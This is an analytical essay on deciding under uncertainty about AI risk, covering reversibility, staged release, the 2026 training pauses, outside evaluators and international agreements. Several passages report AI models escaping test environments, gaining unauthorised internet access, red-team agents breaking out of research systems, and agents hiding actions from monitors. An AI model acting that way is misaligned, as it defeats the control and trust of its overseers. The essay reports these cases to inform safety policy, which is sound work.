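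Weitzman's argument is more useful as a warning about evidence than as a guide to spending. The average can depend mostly on outcomes so rare that there is almost no data on them. An analyst who leaves those outcomes out because nobody can estimate them in effect gives them a probability of zero.

### Bostrom's rule and tiny probabilities

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok for people who want to do good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

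Unlike the worst-case rule, maxipok favors policies that make extinction less likely. Humanity can't remove every risk of extinction, so extinction is the worst possible result of any policy. Bostrom points out that under the worst-case rule, people should then choose whatever would be most enjoyable if the world were about to end.

The rule doesn't always favour caution. If the harm in the government's example were extinction, deploying would give humanity an 80% chance of survival. Never deploying would be better only if humanity's chance of dying out from other causes that the technology could prevent were below 20%. The rule's main weakness is that it gives no weight to the size of the ordinary benefits. It would forbid ending poverty and disease if doing so added a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe.

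The usual defence of the rule is that the stakes are enormous. On Bostrom's estimate of $10^{16}$ future lives, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save

$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$$

lives in expectation. That is 100 million people, so a project with almost no chance of success could outweigh saving a whole country. Larger estimates of the future can justify even less likely projects. Philosophers call a similar problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. If the promised reward is large enough, expected value tells you to pay, however little you believe the stranger.

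If a government ignores any probability below a threshold of, say, one in a million, it has to apply that threshold to a whole programme of research. Suppose a developer ran ten million experiments that each had a one in two million chance of causing a catastrophe. A government that judged each experiment separately would ignore all of them, although together they would have a 99% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. But people can argue about where one programme ends and another begins.

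The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned the stakes themselves. Suppose each century has the same value $v$ and the same risk of extinction $r$. The expected value of the future is then $v(1-r)/r$. If people removed all of this century's risk but left later risks unchanged, the expected value would rise to $v/r$. The gain is

$$\frac{v}{r} - \frac{v(1-r)}{r} = v$$

or one century's worth of value, whatever the risk is. The gain becomes astronomical only if later centuries are much safer or much more valuable than this one. Many people who worry about AI do expect safer centuries to follow, but that is an additional claim and they need to defend it.

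The tiny-probability objection is a good reason to distrust a case for spending billions on a measure that might reduce the risk from AI by one part in a trillion. But it has little force against someone who thinks the risk is 3%, since builders of aircraft and nuclear reactors already take precautions against far smaller risks.

### The choice of a treaty on superintelligence

Barrett and colleagues consider a treaty proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares that would forbid countries from developing superintelligence or allowing work that materially advances towards it. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, humanity could go extinct. If they wrongly sign, they could lose economic, military and medical benefits and fall behind countries that stay out.

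The least-regret rule favours signing if extinction is worse than losing those benefits and the treaty would work. Under expected value, the answer depends on the disputed probability, and under maxipok it depends on whether the treaty would reduce the total risk. The treaty also calls for measures to stop development in countries that haven't joined. If enforcing it could plausibly lead to nuclear war, Steel's consistency test implies that a rule against risking catastrophe might forbid the treaty too.

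Barrett and colleagues note that Yudkowsky and Soares argue much less fully for the treaty than for their claim about the danger. Showing that a treaty is the best way to prevent a catastrophe and that governments have to sign it now takes separate arguments. Someone could believe there is a 50% chance of catastrophe and still oppose the treaty because it would leave the most reckless developers free to continue.

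A country that signed the agreement could later withdraw, and one that refused could later join. Barrett and colleagues list both possibilities under reversibility, but refusing may be harder to reverse. A country that withdrew could restart its research, though it might be far behind its rivals. Joining later would help only if nobody had already built a system that people couldn't control.

Like Winter and Bullock, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments build up technical expertise and their ability to monitor AI. Officials who put the risk at 0.4% and those who put it at 75% could both support these fairly cheap measures. But many of the measures might not be ready if human-level AI arrived as early as some company leaders predict.

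## Building reversibility into rules and release decisions

Officials know least about a new technology when it is easiest to regulate. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time people learn what harm a technology does, jobs and habits depend on it, which makes it harder to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because an early technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only once people have put it into products, sold them widely and arranged their lives around them.

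Collingridge gave the example of the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars did to the air and to cities, whole suburbs depended on them.

He doubted that better forecasting would help much. He advised people to expect mistakes, and so to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, systems that are easy to control and plans that leave several alternatives open. In later work he argued that technologies are hard to correct when they come in large units, take years to build, need a lot of money up front and depend on special infrastructure. Suppose an electricity company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can start one large reactor now or add a 100-megawatt gas turbine every year. If demand stops growing after three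 years, the company can stop at three working turbines, whereas the reactor would still be unfinished and producing no electricity.

Flexibility costs money, because small plants often produce more expensive electricity than a big one. Collingridge's advice is also less useful when the first mistake could be fatal, or when only the person profiting from a technology can correct it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reassess his work in light of more recent concerns about innovators' accountability to the public.

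By his standard, some parts of AI are easy to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. But data centres have nearly every feature on his list, and a business that has replaced its staff with a model can't return to human staff as quickly as the developer can swap models.

### What biologists held back

Biologists have tried several times to act while a technology was still easy to change. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread the virus's genes among people, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic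 resistance, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger. These included sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could barely survive outside the lab. Some experiments remained off limits. The American government turned the agreement into guidelines for the research it funded.

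Government scientists then tested the fear. Under the strictest containment, they put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Officials relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin from engineered bacteria. People learned from the delay, but the scientists had advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of those laboratories depended on public grants, and scientists could study the danger safely indoors.

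Gene drives raised a harder problem because they are meant to spread. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If 0.1% of the gene copies in a population carry a perfect drive that does its hosts no harm, the share after $n$ generations is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{2^n}$$

which is about 64% after ten generations and 98% after twelve. Such a drive might rid a country of malaria mosquitoes, but a few escaped insects could carry it across a continent.

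Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who helped propose gene drives based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, later concluded that he had been wrong to suggest self-sustaining drives for conservation. He and his colleagues designed a "daisy-chain" drive that should die out. One genetic element drives a second, which drives a third, but nothing drives the first. If the first element reduces its carriers' survival by 10% in each generation, about 12% of it remains after twenty generations, and the others lose their advantage in turn.

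The design builds in reversibility but doesn't guarantee it. The researchers noted that the elements could swap DNA and become a self-sustaining drive, and they proposed using dissimilar sequences to make this less likely. As of 2025, nobody had released an engineered gene drive into the wild, so most of what biologists know about these designs comes from models and caged insects. Local failure would also do little to reverse the effects on other species if the target had already disappeared from the area.

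Biologists objected to mirror bacteria at least a decade before they thought anyone could make them. Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They said nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and asked funders not to support the work.

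Discussion since then has mostly been about where research should stop. Scientists who met in Manchester in September 2025 discussed whether restrictions should begin with mirror ribosomes, the machinery a mirror cell would need to make its proteins. Ting Zhu, who builds mirror-image molecules, argued that year for distinguishing them from mirror organisms, since the molecules may make long-lasting drugs. In January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited mirror life when it moved its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight. This attention is useful, but it doesn't bind laboratories that disagree.

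Mirror bacteria are a partial exception to Collingridge's dilemma, because scientists could reason about the danger from chemistry and immunology without building anything. Those scientists were also giving up only a distant prospect, while AI developers are trying to slow down with far more at stake. Anthropic, for instance, raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

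### Rules that name irreversibility

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study major projects before approving them and to list "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" the projects would involve. Congress added the word "Federal" in 2023, which arguably lets an agency leave a private landowner's groundwater off the list.

Courts have used the idea of irreversible commitment mainly to decide when an environmental study is due. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases in Montana's national forests. If a lease let the government forbid all surface disturbance, officials could sell it before doing the full study. If it didn't, they had to do the study first, because after the sale they could restrict drilling but no longer refuse it. AI regulators could use this test without estimating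 the harm, because it depends on whether officials can still refuse the activity.

But the Act doesn't stop an agency from making an irreversible commitment. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, and in 2025 the Court told lower courts to defer heavily to agencies on what a study must cover.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for the most capable models. Its safety chapter lists difficulty of reversal among the features that help make a risk "systemic". A developer that signs the code has to decide in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable, justify this to regulators, and restrict or withdraw a model that exceeds the limit. Irreversibility is only one of several considerations, and the developer proposes the limit. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, though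 the EU's AI Act still applies to Meta.

OpenAI gives irreversibility a more definite role in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a danger if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last condition covers harms that people suffer immediately or that no feasible measure could remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

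The framework covers a danger only if it meets all five conditions, so it can leave out an irremediable harm. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might be irremediable, but nobody has a good way to measure it. The framework also allows OpenAI, under certain conditions, to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing it needed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the document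 would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those aviation and nuclear engineers write. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it.

By November OpenAI had a procedure closer to Collingridge's advice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, employee use and public use, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Researchers now train frontier models without live internet access. A model that fails a review can stay at its current stage, so a mistake need not carry over to the next one. OpenAI uses its own reviewers, though, and the board committee that may oversee them belongs to the OpenAI Foundation.

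### Publishing weights or granting access in stages

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step a developer can take. Even limited sharing can have the same result. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still reverse its decision, as the table shows.

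| Stage | What the developer can take back | What it can't take back |
|---|---|---|
| Use by employees | The model's permissions, or the model itself | Damage from an escape, or stolen weights |
| Public access through the developer's servers | Access for one customer or for everybody | Answers that customers already have, including any they use to train other models |
| Customers adapt the model on the developer's servers | The adapted versions | What customers learned about getting round its safeguards |
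| Published weights | Support and updates | Every copy that others have downloaded |

Thinking Machines, an AI startup, has considered releasing models in stages, roughly starting with access through its servers, then a service for adapting the model, then the weights. In *Import AI 468*, Clark describes how the company tested its open model Inkling before release. Staff ran tests, and four outside organisations looked for misuse, weapons knowledge and signs that people could lose control of the model. The company also trained versions of Inkling to obey harmful requests, since anyone with the weights could do the same. Those versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models did.

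Training a model to misbehave is the right test before releasing weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Judging a new model's danger against that of existing open models is riskier. The comparison makes sense for a single release, because a criminal could use the older model instead. But if developers accept slightly more danger with each release, and each release becomes the baseline for the next, the industry could reach a level of danger that nobody would have accepted in one step.

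A simple calculation shows what the stages could add. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability that the tests missed. If a period of public access would reveal it half the time, and a period of adaptation would reveal half of what remained, the chance of publishing a dangerous model would fall to

$$0.10 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 2.5\%$$

As with any pilot, the benefit depends on who the early users are.

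Withdrawing access to a model can also be harder than it looks. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Businesses that had built products on a model would have stronger reasons to resist. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model should therefore warn customers beforehand that it may do so and help them keep an alternative ready.

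The irreversibility of releasing open weights is also an advantage, because neither a company nor a government can take the model away from people who already have it. Researchers can also examine it without permission. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, a company that sells access to its models, treats this as a question of individual liberty. These benefits are a good reason to publish models that add little to what criminals can already do. For the most capable models, staged access is the better default, because the developer can still publish the weights later but cannot recall them once they are out.

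### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, OpenAI paused training for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

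During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, moved between machines and reached the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions one flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Programmers had fixed the error in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not yet released the fix. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October.

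This is the best evidence so far that even a short pause can teach a developer something useful. OpenAI had a specific question, tested it and found holes that its models might have used. It is weaker evidence that the systems are now safe, because OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results, and a search that finds flaws doesn't reveal how many remain. A second team could help to estimate that. If two teams searched separately, each found ten flaws, and five were the same, a standard method would put the total at

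$$\frac{10 \times 10}{5} = 20$$

Together, the teams would have found 15, leaving about five. The true number would probably be higher, since both teams would tend to find the easy ones.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company can easily reverse that decision by releasing the model later. Delaying the release doesn't remove the dangers of training the model and using it inside the company, the stages where this year's escapes began.

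Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. But on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

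A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei says, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose this delay when it suited the company, whereas the old pledge would have applied even when stopping would have hurt the company most. The new policy lets Anthropic continue when a rival is close behind, which is also when it has the strongest reason to take risks. WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress, so it will also be judging its own work.

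In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks he would notice this in time. The objection is fair, since a promise to stop is worth little unless Anthropic describes the evidence that would trigger it.

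Amodei's most concrete proposal is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. A fixed wait has little effect while each generation takes many months to develop, but it limits how fast models can be used to improve their successors. If each generation has to wait before it works on the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four.

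The limit therefore works best in the fast scenario that people fear most, but Anthropic's version is too short to do much there. The limit also depends on the words "significantly more capable", so a developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, unless regulators compared each model with the last one that had completed the waiting period.

Others want a permanent rule. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would settle whether to allow such AI, which repeated voluntary delays leave open, but it would also give up benefits that nobody can yet measure.

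### Letting outsiders look

A review before public release may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a dangerous model could set up copies of itself inside the company, or corrupt its successor, long before customers see it. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it gains if companies accept this argument, but the attack on Hugging Face supports it.

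Companies may also publish the least when outsiders most need the information. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) models a developer that chooses between cheap, reversible patches and costly changes of direction that are hard to undo. In the model, the developer publishes fewer performance and safety results just before a major change. This prediction is theoretical, but regulators could test it against companies' publication dates.

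Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei promised to admit them in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The terms have varied a great deal. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with an earlier OpenAI trial involving METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the first, and its *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the second.

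| | Anthropic, from October 2026 | OpenAI trial, July to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees | One researcher from each nonprofit |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site |
| Publication | No prior approval, with limited redactions | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |

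The trial found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions hidden from OpenAI's monitors, among other problems. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

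Anthropic's terms are better, but they still let the company redact much of METR's evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the risk that some information could help malicious actors as a second reason for secrecy, besides protecting trade secrets. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies to a given redaction. The larger limitation is that evaluators can report a danger but can't stop the work. Amodei's proposed law would give governments the power to stop it.

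### Agreements between rivals

OpenAI answered Amodei's essay within hours by proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. The proposal resembles the adaptive cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, but OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits.

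Measuring capability would also be difficult. OpenAI wants to rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a limit based on perplexity while its models became much more capable.

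The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, wants governments to limit the inputs to training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules:

1. Nobody may train a model with more than $10^{24}$ calculations.
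2. Anyone who uses between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ needs approval and has to accept monitoring.
3. Nobody may keep more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
4. Countries prohibit research that would advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

The chip limit gives inspectors some time. If each chip manages about $5 \times 10^{14}$ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach the level that requires approval and about four years to reach the prohibited one. Better algorithms would weaken this protection, because models trained within the limit would become more capable each year. The agreement therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

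Governments could later end the halt by raising the thresholds, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might not regain its lead and that governments might keep their new powers to watch researchers. Their proposal also faces Collingridge's dilemma. Chips are traceable now because few companies can make them, but the political will for a treaty doesn't exist. By the time it does, chips and methods may have spread too widely to monitor.

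They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so rivals would have to stop together. Clark describes *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by MIT and Columbia researchers that models two companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that ruins both. If the companies trust each other too little, they race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or never. Faster news about a rival's actions can help, because a company that stops first learns sooner whether the other has followed. But it also makes each company more inclined to wait for the other to stop first, so at moderate trust, slightly more transparency can make an agreement less likely.

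The model has only two companies, and both know how dangerous their technology is, whereas real developers disagree about the danger. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more reporting will always make a slowdown easier. Inspections have to be fast enough that a company can stop without gambling on what its rival will do.

### Small steps, sunk costs and untested exits

Institutions can follow every rule and still lose the ability to reverse a decision. Around 1970, Texas planned a highway through a large city park in San Antonio and wanted to build the sections on either side of the park first. Justice Hugo Black warned that these sections would point at the park like gun barrels, because once they were built, the only sensible route for the middle section would be through the park. An appeals court stopped the work in 1971. Congress then released the project from federal control,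 and Texas built the road with its own money.

AI developers can make the same mistake without planning to. The share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic has risen steeply, and a manager who compared each month only with the one before might have approved every increase. Reviews should compare the present with a fixed starting point and take place before people lose the skills they would need to reverse the change.

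Money already spent also makes people reluctant to stop. The Tellico Dam in Tennessee was nearly complete when the Supreme Court halted it in 1978 to protect a small fish, the snail darter. A committee of senior officials then unanimously refused to grant an exemption. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist, pointed out that although the dam was 95% complete, its benefits didn't justify even the cost of finishing it. Congress ordered it finished anyway. Biologists later found the fish in other rivers, so the feared extinction did not happen, but the valley is still under water.

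A partly trained model is a similar investment. Clark reports Mowshowitz's conclusion that OpenAI kept training the model whose agents had broken into its systems, although it could have returned to a version saved before the break-in. Clark, who works for a competitor, says he has no inside knowledge and urges OpenAI to explain what it did. If the account is right, the company repaired the environment but may have kept habits the model learned there. Developers could reduce the temptation to continue by saving versions often and deciding before a training run which incidents would make them return to an earlier one.

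Plans for stopping can also fail when people need them. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which stores code for programmers, accidentally deleted the company's main database. Staff discovered that none of their five backup and replication methods was working reliably, and recovered most of the data from a copy that someone happened to make six hours earlier. OpenAI now has a system that it says can cut off a research job within 35 seconds, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published neither independent test results nor figures on how often staff have used it.

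Stopping one job is also much easier than doing without AI across a company. A developer that claims it could return to research without AI should switch the models off for a week and record which tasks nobody on the staff can still do.
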